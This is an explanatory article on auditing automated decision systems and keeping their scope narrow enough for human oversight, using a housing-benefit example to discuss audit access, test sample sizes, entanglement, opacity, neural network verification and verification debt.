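# Auditing automated decision systems, and limiting their scope so that people can oversee them

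## What is an automated decision system, and what does an audit of one involve?

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or cases, or makes recommendations that a person then acts on. Public bodies use these systems to award benefits and select claims for fraud checks, banks use them to set credit limits, and employers use them to screen applicants. The software may be a short list of fixed rules or a large neural network. An audit is a systematic, independent, evidence-based check of the system against stated standards. Human oversight means people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what the system does. How well audits and oversight work depends a good deal on how engineers build the system. One proposal for keeping both possible is to give each system a narrow task, with few steps between human checks.

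### What counts as the system

The definition includes recommendations because a person who approves a machine's advice may add little to it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) likewise includes any automated process that produces a decision about someone's rights, interests or entitlements, or information that a human decision-maker relies on, even in part. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies stricter rules only when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Canada's federal directive covers both full and partial automation of administrative decisions, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. A Canadian government consultation paper on GCcollab proposed dropping the word "recommend" from the directive, because readers could take the word to set a high bar for including systems that influence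 a decision without making it.

Suppose a city agency decides claims for housing benefit. A tenant submits a form, a tenancy agreement, proof of identity and wage slips, and the agency must establish who the tenant is, what the household earns, whether the rules entitle it to help, and how much to pay. If software drafts a refusal and a caseworker signs it, the agency is using an automated decision system under a broad definition of the term, though perhaps not under the GDPR's stricter one.

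*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) uses a broad definition of an automated decision system, taken from the research group AlgorithmWatch, that covers the decision model, the code, the input data and "the entire environment surrounding its use". The paper defines the system this broadly because most serious errors come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. For example, the agency's program could correctly follow a rule for calculating income that somebody had copied wrongly from the statute.

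### Audit, auditability and oversight

Some auditors are more independent than others of the organisation they audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who work for the organisation, from external auditors, whom the organisation hires, and from third parties such as regulators and journalists, whom it neither employs nor hires. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), outsiders tend to distrust internal audits, partly because organisations rarely share the results.

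Auditability means the features of a system and its records that make an audit possible. Verma, Padh and Thelisson also distinguish it from two notions often confused with it: transparency, the availability of information about a system's design, data and use, and explainability, which means making the workings of a decision understandable to people. A system can have either without being auditable. The housing agency could publish all its source code but keep no log of which wage slips the program used for which claim. It could send every tenant a clear explanation ("your income is above the limit") but be unable to show that it applied the same limit to everyone. Or it could publish nothing, keep complete logs, and open them to a court-appointed examiner. The system would then be auditable, though not very transparent. This would fit the wording of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global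 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which calls for the decisions and actions of AI agents to stay reconstructible and verifiable by "authorised parties". Transparency and explainability do make an auditor's work easier, as Verma and colleagues accept.

A small gap in the records can prevent an auditor from reaching a verdict. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, software built on language models that can send messages, make payments and take other actions. It allows an auditor three verdicts on a rule: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the question is undecidable. The paper proves that if checking a rule requires a certain field, and none of the relevant records contains it, the verdict is undecidable however many other events the log holds. Suppose the housing agency requires a caseworker to approve each refusal before the letter goes out.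 If the log has no field for the time of approval, nobody can check whether any refusal followed that rule.

The organisation's claims must also be checkable. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, ask for four things to be specified before anyone looks at evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our system is fair" specifies none of these. A checkable claim would be "A caseworker approved every refusal in March before the letter left, under version 3 of the procedure", if the agency also names the records and the rule for reaching a verdict. One proven exception would contradict that claim. Supporting it is much harder, because the auditor must first establish that the records cover every refusal, ideally from a source that the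 decision software does not write, such as the mail server's log.

Human oversight differs from audit mainly in who does it and when. Caseworkers and their managers oversee the system while it processes claims, whereas an auditor with some distance from the work later examines what they and the software did. Effective oversight takes more than putting a person next to the software. That person needs, among other things, the authority to override a decision without fear of repercussions and access to all the information needed to evaluate it, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's (2025) summary of a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator. A later EDPS checklist (2026) adds that oversight should be proportionate to risk, with more formal and fail-safe procedures where a wrong decision could do serious harm, as refusing someone help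 with the rent surely could.

### Reviewability

Cobbe, Lee and Singh think that too much research on accountability has gone into explaining models, when many problems start elsewhere, such as in the purpose chosen for the system or in a bad assumption about how staff would use it. Their alternative, reviewability, calls for records of the whole decision process. They take the idea from English administrative law, where a court reviewing a public body's decision generally examines how the decision was made, not whether the outcome was right. The court asks whether the decision-maker weighed all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, avoided the appearance of bias, and did not hand the whole decision to someone else. It can often answer those questions without knowing how a model works.

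Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages with twelve steps: commissioning (procurement, problem definition, impact assessment), model building (data collection, pre-processing, training, testing), decision-making (deployment, use, consequences) and investigation (audit, disclosure). The housing agency's record would therefore run from the minutes of the meeting that approved the purchase to what happened to tenants after a refusal. The records must capture what staff and software actually did, since daily practice departs from the manual. They must also be selective, because logging everything overwhelms reviewers and creates a privacy risk for the people in the files. Each record should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will need it.

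### What the auditor examines

An auditor may examine a single decision, the system's behaviour over many cases, or the process of building and running the system, and each requires different evidence.

An auditor might examine a refused claim in which the tenant's wage slip shows 1,200 euros for a calendar month, below the income limit of 1,250. The software treated this as four weeks' pay, so it multiplied by 13, divided by 12 and got 1,300. To find this error, the auditor needs the case file as it stood on the day of the decision, the versions of the software and rules then in force, the income figure, any change a caseworker made, and the letter that was sent. Nian and colleagues divide the auditor's task into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They grade the trustworthiness of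 records from a table that anyone can alter unnoticed up to digitally signed entries that an outsider can verify without relying on the original system.

An auditor can learn little about other claims from one wrong refusal. To judge how the system behaves over many cases, the auditor needs a large set of past decisions, the characteristics of the people concerned and, where possible, the correct answers. Experienced caseworkers could perhaps supply those answers by deciding a random sample afresh. The auditor can also submit invented claims and compare the results. Either way, somebody must first choose the standard for judging the results. In the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, critics found that among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to get a medium or high risk rating.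 The developers replied that among people with the same score, black and white defendants reoffended at about the same rate. Cobbe and colleagues point out that these two definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible, so more data would not have settled the argument.

Simple software needs this kind of audit too. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO chose which students' grants to check using a rule with only three factors: type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Verma and colleagues report that audits with access to DUO's data and documents showed that the rule indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. Someone who only read the rule could have missed this. The government announced 61 million euros in compensation.

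To learn why nobody caught the wage-slip error before launch, the auditor has to look beyond the refused claim and the statistics and examine the process. The evidence is specifications, contracts, impact assessments, test results, change logs, training materials and conversations with staff. It can expose a bad choice early. Around 2017, Facebook gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of "likes" in one of the formulas that ranked its News Feed, and this amplified emotional content. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have led the company to justify or drop that number.

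Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of assuming that good findings about one part of a system hold for the whole. One of their examples, in which an auditor tests one configuration while the organisation runs another, applies well beyond the large AI developers they write about. If the housing agency's supplier changes the model's instructions in June, a sample of May decisions in which the auditor found no problems no longer describes the system that tenants face.

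### How much access the auditor gets

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into four kinds.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A use at the housing agency |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submits inputs and sees outputs | Send in invented claims that differ only in how often the tenant gets paid |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs | Find refusals where approval had almost the same probability |
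| White-box | The model's weights and internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Search systematically for files that make the model fail |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, data, deployment details, internal test results | Trace an error to a dataset or a design decision |

Definitions of grey-box access vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to the logs, prompts and records of actions around a model, but not to its weights. Organisations that deploy another company's model typically have this kind of access. The housing agency would probably be in that position, able to give an auditor its own logs but not the internals of a model it does not own. In Australia, an applicant failed to get information on how software calculated rental subsidies because the system belonged to a third party and was protected intellectual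 property. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want procurement contracts to let buyers audit their suppliers or compel them to provide information.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the model. The same training data and procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so only queries to the finished model give direct evidence of what it does. Some months earlier, Casper and colleagues had stressed the limits of such access. Queries cover a tiny share of the possible inputs, a developer who knows the tests can tune the outputs to pass them, and an auditor who can only send queries cannot study a system's components separately. Cen and Alur agree that queries alone are not always enough. Queries are well suited to studying behaviour over many cases, but they are a poor way to investigate a single past decision, such as a claim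 refused last year, because rerunning the claim only shows what the current model does with it. The log from the time of the decision is more useful for that purpose than the model's weights.

Audits that require deeper access take longer. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for developers of the most capable models. An audit at the lowest level takes weeks or a few months and relies on query access and limited internal documents. The next level takes at least months and adds partial access to internals and interviews with staff across several departments. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. An auditor who gets too little access should report that as a finding. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves the lowest of its four ratings for "inadequate access", and a system that receives this rating at any stage of its life also receives it overall.

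### Two designs, and an argument for one of them

The housing agency can build its system in two ways. In version A, one large AI model reads the tenant's file and issues the decision. In version B, separate parts extract the facts from the documents, match the tenant's identity, calculate income, apply the eligibility rules and order the payment, and each passes a defined result to the next.

The wage-slip error is easier to find in version B. The extraction part outputs a field, "pay period: four weeks", and anyone who compares that field with the slip can see that it is wrong. In version A the agency can log the file, the model's version and the letter, and it can ask the model to write out its reasoning, but the pay period may not exist anywhere as a result that someone can test separately. Version B still does not guarantee a human check, because its five parts could run from end to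 end in a second with nobody watching. Splitting the system into parts, which is called decomposition, only creates places for checkpoints, where work stops until a person or an independent test has accepted the result so far.

The argument for narrow systems like version B has four premises.

1. **Large systems resist audit.** A monolithic system, one that takes a case from raw input to final decision with no intermediate result that anyone can check separately, leaves an auditor unable to tell where an error arose.
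2. **Unchecked conclusions accumulate.** Later decisions come to rely on machine conclusions that nobody has verified, and the checking still owed on them, their verification debt, grows.
3. **Human checking capacity is limited.** Reviewers have only so many hours and so much attention, while software can produce conclusions far faster than people can examine them.
4. **Narrow scope and few steps bring the work back within that capacity.** Scope means the limits on a system's inputs, the questions it answers, the data it may use and the actions it may take; a reasoning step is one inference or operation whose result later ones rely on. This premise could fail even if the other three hold, because splitting a system up might create as much checking as it saves.

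## Why is one large system harder to audit than several small ones?

A large system is harder to audit partly because there are more possible cases to check. Suppose the housing agency's software decides each claim from 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the tenant has a signed lease, lives with a partner or has a job. That makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible claims. An auditor who sees only the final decisions and knows nothing about how the software combines the facts would have to test every possible claim to be certain that none is decided wrongly.

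Now suppose the agency splits the software in two. The first part uses ten of the facts to determine only whether the household's income is below the limit. The second part uses that result and the other ten facts to decide the claim. The first part has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. The second has 2¹¹ = 2,048, because the first part's result counts as an eleventh input. The auditor can now test every possible input to both parts with 3,072 checks, while the single system needs about 341 times as many.

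This works only if nothing else passes between the two parts. If the second part can also read the wage slips, or if the first part writes to a database that the second part reads, the auditor must again test combinations across the whole system. The auditor also needs a standard for judging the intermediate answer, which is easy to set for an income limit but hard for something like "seems to be in genuine hardship". Some decisions can't be split this way because the right outcome depends on all 20 facts together, and a single yes or no leaves out relevant information about the first ten.

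Engineers who verify safety-critical systems call this assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes its simplest form, in which the engineer shows that one component has the desired property as long as some assumption holds, and then shows that a second component makes the assumption true. At the housing agency, the assumption would be that the income answer is right. The main difficulty in practice is finding an assumption that is strong enough for the first component to rely on and weak enough for the second to guarantee.

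Leftover experimental code also multiplies the cases to check. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers, describes how developers write experiments into working software as extra branches, because adding each one takes little work. Ten branches that can be switched on or off independently give 1,024 versions of the program to test. The paper's example of the danger is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code.

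### How many cases a test needs

Real claims contain amounts, dates and scanned documents, so auditors can't test every possible case and test a sample instead. Suppose the software gets each claim wrong with the same small probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n randomly chosen claims all come out right is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If the auditor finds no errors, they can rule out any value of p that would have made that result less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The borderline value is therefore about 3/n, so after n cases without an error, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

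To show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs to check about 30,000 claims and find no errors. If one error turns up, the auditor needs about 47,000. These figures assume that somebody knows the right answer to each claim and that the sample resembles future claims.

If the agency makes 40 kinds of decision (new claims, changes of address, overpayments and so on) and wants this bound for each, it needs to test 30,000 cases of each kind, or 1.2 million altogether. A sample of 30,000 drawn from all 40 kinds would contain only 750 of each if they were equally common, and 750 cases without a failure only put the failure rate for that kind below 1 in 250. The first audit needs 1.2 million cases whether one system makes all 40 kinds of decision or 40 systems make one each.

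The single system takes more work to audit again after a change. If developers modify it to improve its handling of overpayments, the auditor cannot assume that it still makes the other 39 kinds of decision as before, and must check all 1.2 million cases again to have the same assurance. If overpayments have their own system, and no other system uses its output, the auditor needs to check only 30,000 cases. If there is one such change a month, the auditor would check 14.4 million cases a year with the single system and 360,000 with separate systems.

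The gap narrows if the agency keeps its 1.2 million test cases and their correct answers. A computer can then rerun the cases overnight, and staff need to check only the claims whose outcome changed. But the cases are weaker evidence the second time. If the developers used them to find and fix the fault, a clean result may show only that the new version fits those cases. The stored answers also go out of date whenever the benefit rules change.

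This arithmetic is a good reason to split a system by kind of decision, but it gives little reason to split it by step. Version B of the housing system has five parts in sequence, and a mistake in any of them can cause it to refuse a claim wrongly. To show from separate tests that the whole chain errs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 claims, the agency would have to hold each part to about 1 in 50,000, which takes 150,000 test cases per part. Testing the chain from end to end takes only 30,000. Splitting by step therefore has to be justified by other advantages. For example, the part that calculates income may be a short formula that an auditor can check completely without sampling.

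Testing is even more limited when failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft software allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A tester would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure when running one copy, and 114 years when running 10,000 copies.

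Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also rejected two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from the bugs developers have already removed. For one program in their data, the trend suggested that developers would have to remove 23 bugs before the software was reliable enough, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

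Benefit decisions do not need failure rates as low as aviation's, and Butler and Finelli accept that testing is feasible for slow systems that a tester can run much faster than in real use. But someone still has to establish the right answer to every test case. An agency that decides 20,000 claims a year would need a year and a half of claims for 30,000 test cases, and 60 years of claims for 1.2 million. For its rarer decisions, it would have to accept a weaker bound or rely on invented claims, which may not resemble real ones. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise finds that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

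### Entanglement

The retesting figure assumes that a change made for one kind of decision may affect the other 39. This is a reasonable assumption for software that learns from data. Sculley and colleagues call the problem entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the typical values of one of a model's many inputs shift, retraining may alter the weights of all the others. Adding or removing an input may have the same effect, as may changing the training settings or the choice of data.

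For example, suppose a small model scores claims for the risk of overpayment, adding 3 points for each recent job change and 1 point for each change of address, and that claimants average half a job change more for each extra change of address. The agency decides that counting job changes is unfair to casual workers, so it removes them from the inputs and retrains the model by ordinary least squares. The weight on address changes rises from 1 to 2.5 (that is, 1 + 3 × 0.5), because they now also serve as a proxy for job changes. The effect of an address change on the score has more than doubled, although the address data is the same. A large neural network has millions or billions of weights, and it uses many of the same ones for decisions about quite different things.

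Entanglement also makes faults hard to locate. When version A mistakes a month's wages for four weeks' pay, the auditor has no intermediate result to check, but can still submit the same claim with different wages and note where approval turns into refusal. With an income limit of 1,250 euros, the switch would come at about 1,154 (1,250 × 12/13), and a sharp auditor might recognise the ratio. But the model would behave in the same way if it read the pay period correctly and applied a limit of 1,154. To tell the two explanations apart, the auditor has to think of another experiment, perhaps with pensioners. An auditor may still be able to locate a fault in a monolithic system, but the search depends on guessing the right hypothesis, and it gets harder if the model's answers vary from one run to the next.

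Version A is also harder to repair, for the same reason. The developers might train the model on more wage slips, but nobody could predict how this would affect its reading of pension statements. In version B, they would correct the extraction part and leave the rest unchanged.

Sculley and colleagues suggest isolating models where a problem "decomposes naturally", but they do not consider separate models inherently safe. If one model learns from another's output, it may adapt to the other model's errors, and correcting those errors can then make it perform worse. Such faults between models are one reason not to split a system up.

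### Opacity

An auditor who can see everything inside a model may still not understand it. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell gives three reasons an algorithm can be opaque. Its owner may keep it secret. The people looking at it may lack the technical training to read it. Or the model may combine so many inputs and weights at once that its workings do not match human reasoning, and even a specialist with the code and the data cannot follow them.

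Small systems help mainly with the last of these. A supplier can keep a three-line formula secret as easily as a neural network, and a caseworker who cannot read code is no better off with five short programs than with one long one. Splitting the system up may still help the caseworker a little, because they can read a field such as "pay period: four weeks" without knowing how the software produced it.

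The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a related problem "epistemic opacity". Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, describes it as the responsible person's inability to survey, in good time, the steps from a known input to a desired output. By this definition, opacity depends on the person and the deadline. A calculation that an engineer could trace in a month is opaque to a caseworker who must sign a refusal by Friday. Schliesser considers large language models opaque even to their engineers while they run, and possibly afterwards. This can make it harder to learn from failures. Investigators can use an aircraft's recorders to reconstruct a crash, but an investigator of a language model may find out which output contributed to an error and still not be sure which instructions or internal states caused it.

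Readers of Schliesser's essay replied that organisations have always relied on human experts whose thinking nobody can survey, and Schliesser agrees that this is the same kind of opacity. The comparison weakens the argument somewhat. But one reader, D. S. Battistoli, pointed out that a ruler could at least send someone to ask the officials why they had made their decisions. This difference seems important for audit because, although the officials' answers might be false or incomplete, an auditor could compare them with one another and with the files.

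*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), an essay by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, defines two further terms that help describe what a small system offers. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time and reach the same output. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp. A short decision tree usually has both properties. A tree with thousands of branches may be decomposable, but no one could hold all of it in mind, so a model can be hard to understand even when its parts are simple. Version B is decomposable down to its five parts, but its extraction part may well be a neural network that is neither simulatable nor decomposable. The auditor then has to test that part from the outside, though on a much narrower question than whether the tenant should get help with the rent.

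Even a model that anyone can simulate may have effects that nobody expects, as the Dutch student finance agency's three-factor rule did.

### Proof

Tests cover only the cases that somebody tried, whereas a proof could cover every case. Verifying a neural network f in this sense means proving that the output f(x) has a stated property for every input x in some set. Verification tools search for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output lacks the property. If they can establish that none exists, they have proved the property.

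Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, that work established that verifying such networks is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest among those whose solutions are quick to check, and every known method for solving them can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

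The proof uses a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which computer scientists already knew to be NP-complete. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", where each letter stands for yes or no, and the question is whether some choice of yeses and noes satisfies all of them. Anyone can turn such a puzzle into a small network:

- Each letter becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.
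- The condition "a or b or not c" becomes the unit ReLU(c − a − b). This gives 1 when c is yes and both a and b are no, the only combination that breaks the condition, and 0 for the other seven.
- The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every condition holds.
- The second output adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the inputs x. Each of these terms is zero when x is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the second output exposes any input that is not a plain yes or no.

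An input that brings the first output to 1 and keeps the second at 0 exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known method can do. The network needs only one hidden layer, with one unit per condition and two per letter. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 test problems built on this principle, with networks of exactly this size. The competition uses them to catch errors in the verification tools.

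The difficulty comes from the bend in each ReLU. Once a tool has determined which units are active and which give zero, the network reduces to simple linear arithmetic. If it cannot determine this in advance for k units, it may have to consider up to 2ᵏ combinations. Tools avoid most of these by calculating rough limits on the output and splitting the problem into cases only where the limits are too loose. Vorobyov and Ilyushin show how limits become loose with an example in which x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, so their sum and their difference each lie between −2 and 2. Adding the sum and the difference gives 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a tool that doesn't track how both depend on x₁ and x₂ can only conclude that the total lies between −4 and 4. Over many layers, such overestimates grow until the limits are too loose to prove anything.

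The top two tools in the 2026 competition nonetheless settled most of the 3,373 problems in the main track, though the problems vary greatly in size. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up settled 3,108. Stony Brook researchers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, so the tools may improve quickly.

| Task | Weights and other parameters | What the tool must settle | Problems |
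|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | About 4,000 | Whether rewording a sentence can change its class | 1,080 |
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 in each of 45 networks | Ten properties of the advice | 186 |
| Images, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Whether tiny changes to the pixels can change the class | 200 |
| Images, medium networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same | 200 |
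| Images, large network | 138 million | The same, for between one pixel and all 150,528 | 18 |

Nearly a third of the problems in the main track concern networks with about 4,000 parameters, so the overall success rate of 94% is weak evidence about large ones. Most of the properties are also narrow. Proving that slight noise cannot change the label of one photograph, for example, is much weaker than proving that a network labels photographs correctly.

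Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. In one comparison that Ladner and colleagues report, widening an image network raised the share of problems that α,β-CROWN could not settle within 1,000 seconds from 6.6% to 14.3%, but widening the same design made no difference under a different training setting. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the rough ceiling for verification at around 10 million parameters, beyond which tools either run out of time or produce limits too loose to be useful. It considers all current large language models effectively unverifiable. The competition's network of 138 million parameters shows that this ceiling is not absolute, at least for narrow questions. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) places the ceiling far lower, at networks of 64 to 512 neurons, for tools that check a network's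 program code, including its rounding errors. The easiest problems in that study were individual components of a network.

If version A of the housing system runs on a large language model, nobody can currently prove much about its decisions. Even with a faster tool, the agency would have to write down the property it wants to prove. A tool can work with a property like "the income figure equals the sum of the monthly wages", but no one has a formula that defines "this scanned wage slip shows four weeks' pay" in terms of pixels. Sculley and colleagues remark that developers turn to machine learning precisely when they cannot express the desired behaviour in ordinary program logic.

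Splitting the system up lets the agency prove what it can and test the rest. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes such a method for machines controlled by a neural network. The engineer works out what the network must do for the whole machine to be safe, checks the network against that requirement with a specialised tool, and proves the rest with conventional proof-checking software. However, splitting a system into small parts does not always make it easier to verify with existing tools. One set of competition problems comes from a database system that used a tree of small networks, in which the first network selected which of the others to use. Verification tools could not easily handle that selection step, so the researchers who proposed the problems trained one larger network to replace the tree.

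### Is opacity a choice?

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, disputes the idea that some systems are too complex to understand. Somebody built each system for a purpose and judged it good enough, and an outsider can ask for the reasons. An outsider can also compare the system's inputs with its outputs and their consequences. If neither is possible, the reason is usually who has power over whom: the owner will not show the documents, or the authorities do not act on what they know. Burrell argues that complexity itself makes systems opaque, but Kroll answers that complexity is also a choice, and that aviation has many complex systems with robust guarantees of safety.

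Kroll is surely right about responsibility. An agency that chose its software should not be able to blame the mathematics when it cannot explain a refusal. But the objection weakens the first premise less than it might seem to, because Kroll concedes that fundamental mathematical limits make some software difficult or impossible to analyse. Kroll adds that designers can avoid those limits by building systems that support analysis, which is close to the argument for version B. Aviation engineers have long held a similar view. Johnson and Butler write in *Design for Validation*, also from NASA, that formal verification is feasible only if engineers design the system for it, and that reliability analysis requires a low number of interacting components. The guarantees that Kroll admires therefore come partly from limits on design, since Butler and Finelli's figures show that testing alone cannot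 support them.

The objection is less convincing for general-purpose AI models, which became common after Kroll wrote. Kroll expects builders to explain in the design documents why they thought the system suitable. The developer of a large language model never considered housing benefit in particular, so its documents can provide little evidence about whether the model reads wage slips correctly. The agency cannot redesign the model to make it easier to analyse, but it can choose which tasks to give the model and what evidence to collect first. Kroll would call it malpractice to let such a model refuse claims before anyone had established that it was fit to do so.

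## What happens when unchecked machine conclusions build on one another?

A wrong conclusion does more damage when other decisions rely on it before anyone notices the mistake. When the housing agency's software mistakes a month's wages for four weeks' pay, it calculates the tenant's monthly income as 1,300 euros instead of 1,200. The agency may then use that figure to refuse the claim, demand repayment of earlier benefit and select the tenant for a fraud check, which may delay the tenant's next claim. If a caseworker later corrects the income figure, the repayment demand and the fraud check will continue unless someone knows they were based on the wrong figure.

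Several writers describe this problem as a kind of debt, though they don't all mean the same thing by it.

### From technical debt to intellectual debt

The metaphor of debt comes from software. Developers who write code hastily get a working product sooner but have to spend extra time on it later, and in 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared this to borrowing money. This technical debt can stay hidden for years. In 2012 the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine patch to its old and tangled payment software, and millions of customers could not withdraw money or make payments. The bank needed days to work out what had gone wrong and reconstruct the data.

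In 2019 the law professor Jonathan Zittrain extended the metaphor to "intellectual debt", which people take on when they use an answer without knowing why it works. Medicine has always done this; chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but no one explained how it works until 1995. Zittrain accepts that such debt is often worth having, but expects machine learning to create far more of it, because machine learning finds predictive patterns without a theory of cause and effect.

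Zittrain gives three reasons for concern. The first is that without a theory, people cannot tell how a system will handle an unusual case. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to a person, and a Google image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. The second is that systems take in one another's output, so errors can arise from their interaction even if each works as intended. The third is that if companies and funders are satisfied with answers that work, fewer researchers will look for the theory behind them, and those who do may find that a company holds the data they need.

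Zittrain illustrates the second concern with two Amazon booksellers who let software set their prices for the same used textbook on fly genetics in 2011. One program set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059% of the first's, so each round multiplied both prices by about 1.27. Starting from 50 dollars, 44 rounds would take the book past 1.7 million dollars, which is roughly the price at which a biologist noticed it. Both programs were simple, and an auditor who examined either one separately would have found a sensible rule. But each program treated the other's output as a real market price, and for some time nobody checked. Keeping systems small evidently does not prevent such failures if the systems rely on each other's unchecked results.

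### Verification debt

Intellectual debt is a lack of explanations and verification debt is a lack of checks, and either can exist without the other. Doctors had plenty of evidence that aspirin relieved pain before anyone could explain why. A caseworker may understand the agency's income formula perfectly but never have checked the wages that went into it.

In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) define verification debt as the validation work that people must still complete before they can rely on a claim, method or result. In scientific research done with AI, they write, this debt arises because AI produces material faster than experts can evaluate it, and because evaluating it may take more expertise and attention than the people involved have. An output's length is a poor guide to how much work it takes to check. A brief answer may introduce an assumption that takes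 days to investigate, while an expert may need very little time to check a long summary of familiar material.

Under this definition, delay alone creates no debt. A speculative idea can stay unchecked as long as everyone can see that it is provisional and nobody treats it as established. The debt begins when a later claim or decision relies on the idea. At the housing agency, an unchecked income figure in a draft file is harmless. Once the agency sends a refusal based on that figure, it must check the figure even if it happens to be right, because verification debt means that the grounds for relying on a conclusion are incomplete, whether or not the conclusion is true.

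One of Amazon's service incidents in March 2026 fits the definition. By Amazon's account, reported in *Epistemological Debt* (Ginac, 2026), an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon later corrected the wiki. Checking the advice against a current source could have revealed the problem, although Ginac notes that the public record doesn't show what the engineer knew or how much time pressure there was.

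When someone skips a check, the work of finding and fixing errors often falls on someone else. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that hasty users of generative AI leave the judges, teachers, clients and colleagues who receive their work to correct or reject it. Productivity figures for the immediate user therefore overstate the gain. In the wage-slip case, the agency saves a few minutes by not checking the pay period, and the tenant spends an afternoon collecting documents for an appeal. The tenant is then doing the agency's checking, and the error remains if the tenant doesn't appeal.

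### Understanding and incentives

An organisation could check every result and still not understand its own software. Ginac uses "epistemological debt" for the share of a system's behaviour that nobody who maintains it can currently explain. This debt grows in two ways when AI writes the code. New maintainers accept generated changes without ever learning how the system works, and those who know it well stop working out changes themselves, so their knowledge gradually goes out of date.

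Ginac gives an invented example of an engineer who built the part of a payment service that retries failed payments. Over six months, AI-generated changes rework it. The engineer reviews and approves each one, and every test passes. Then customers start reporting duplicate charges. The engineer goes straight to the check that should catch duplicates and finds it working. One of the generated changes gives each retry a new identifier, so the check correctly treats every retry as a new payment. Although the engineer had reviewed every change, they looked in the wrong place because they were confident in knowledge of the code that was out of date.

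The framework predicts that organisations that rely heavily on AI for their code will take longer to diagnose unfamiliar failures, though not longer to notice them. Researchers could test this, but nobody has. For newcomers, Ginac cites an experiment in which developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library understood it less well. There is no comparable measurement for experienced maintainers.

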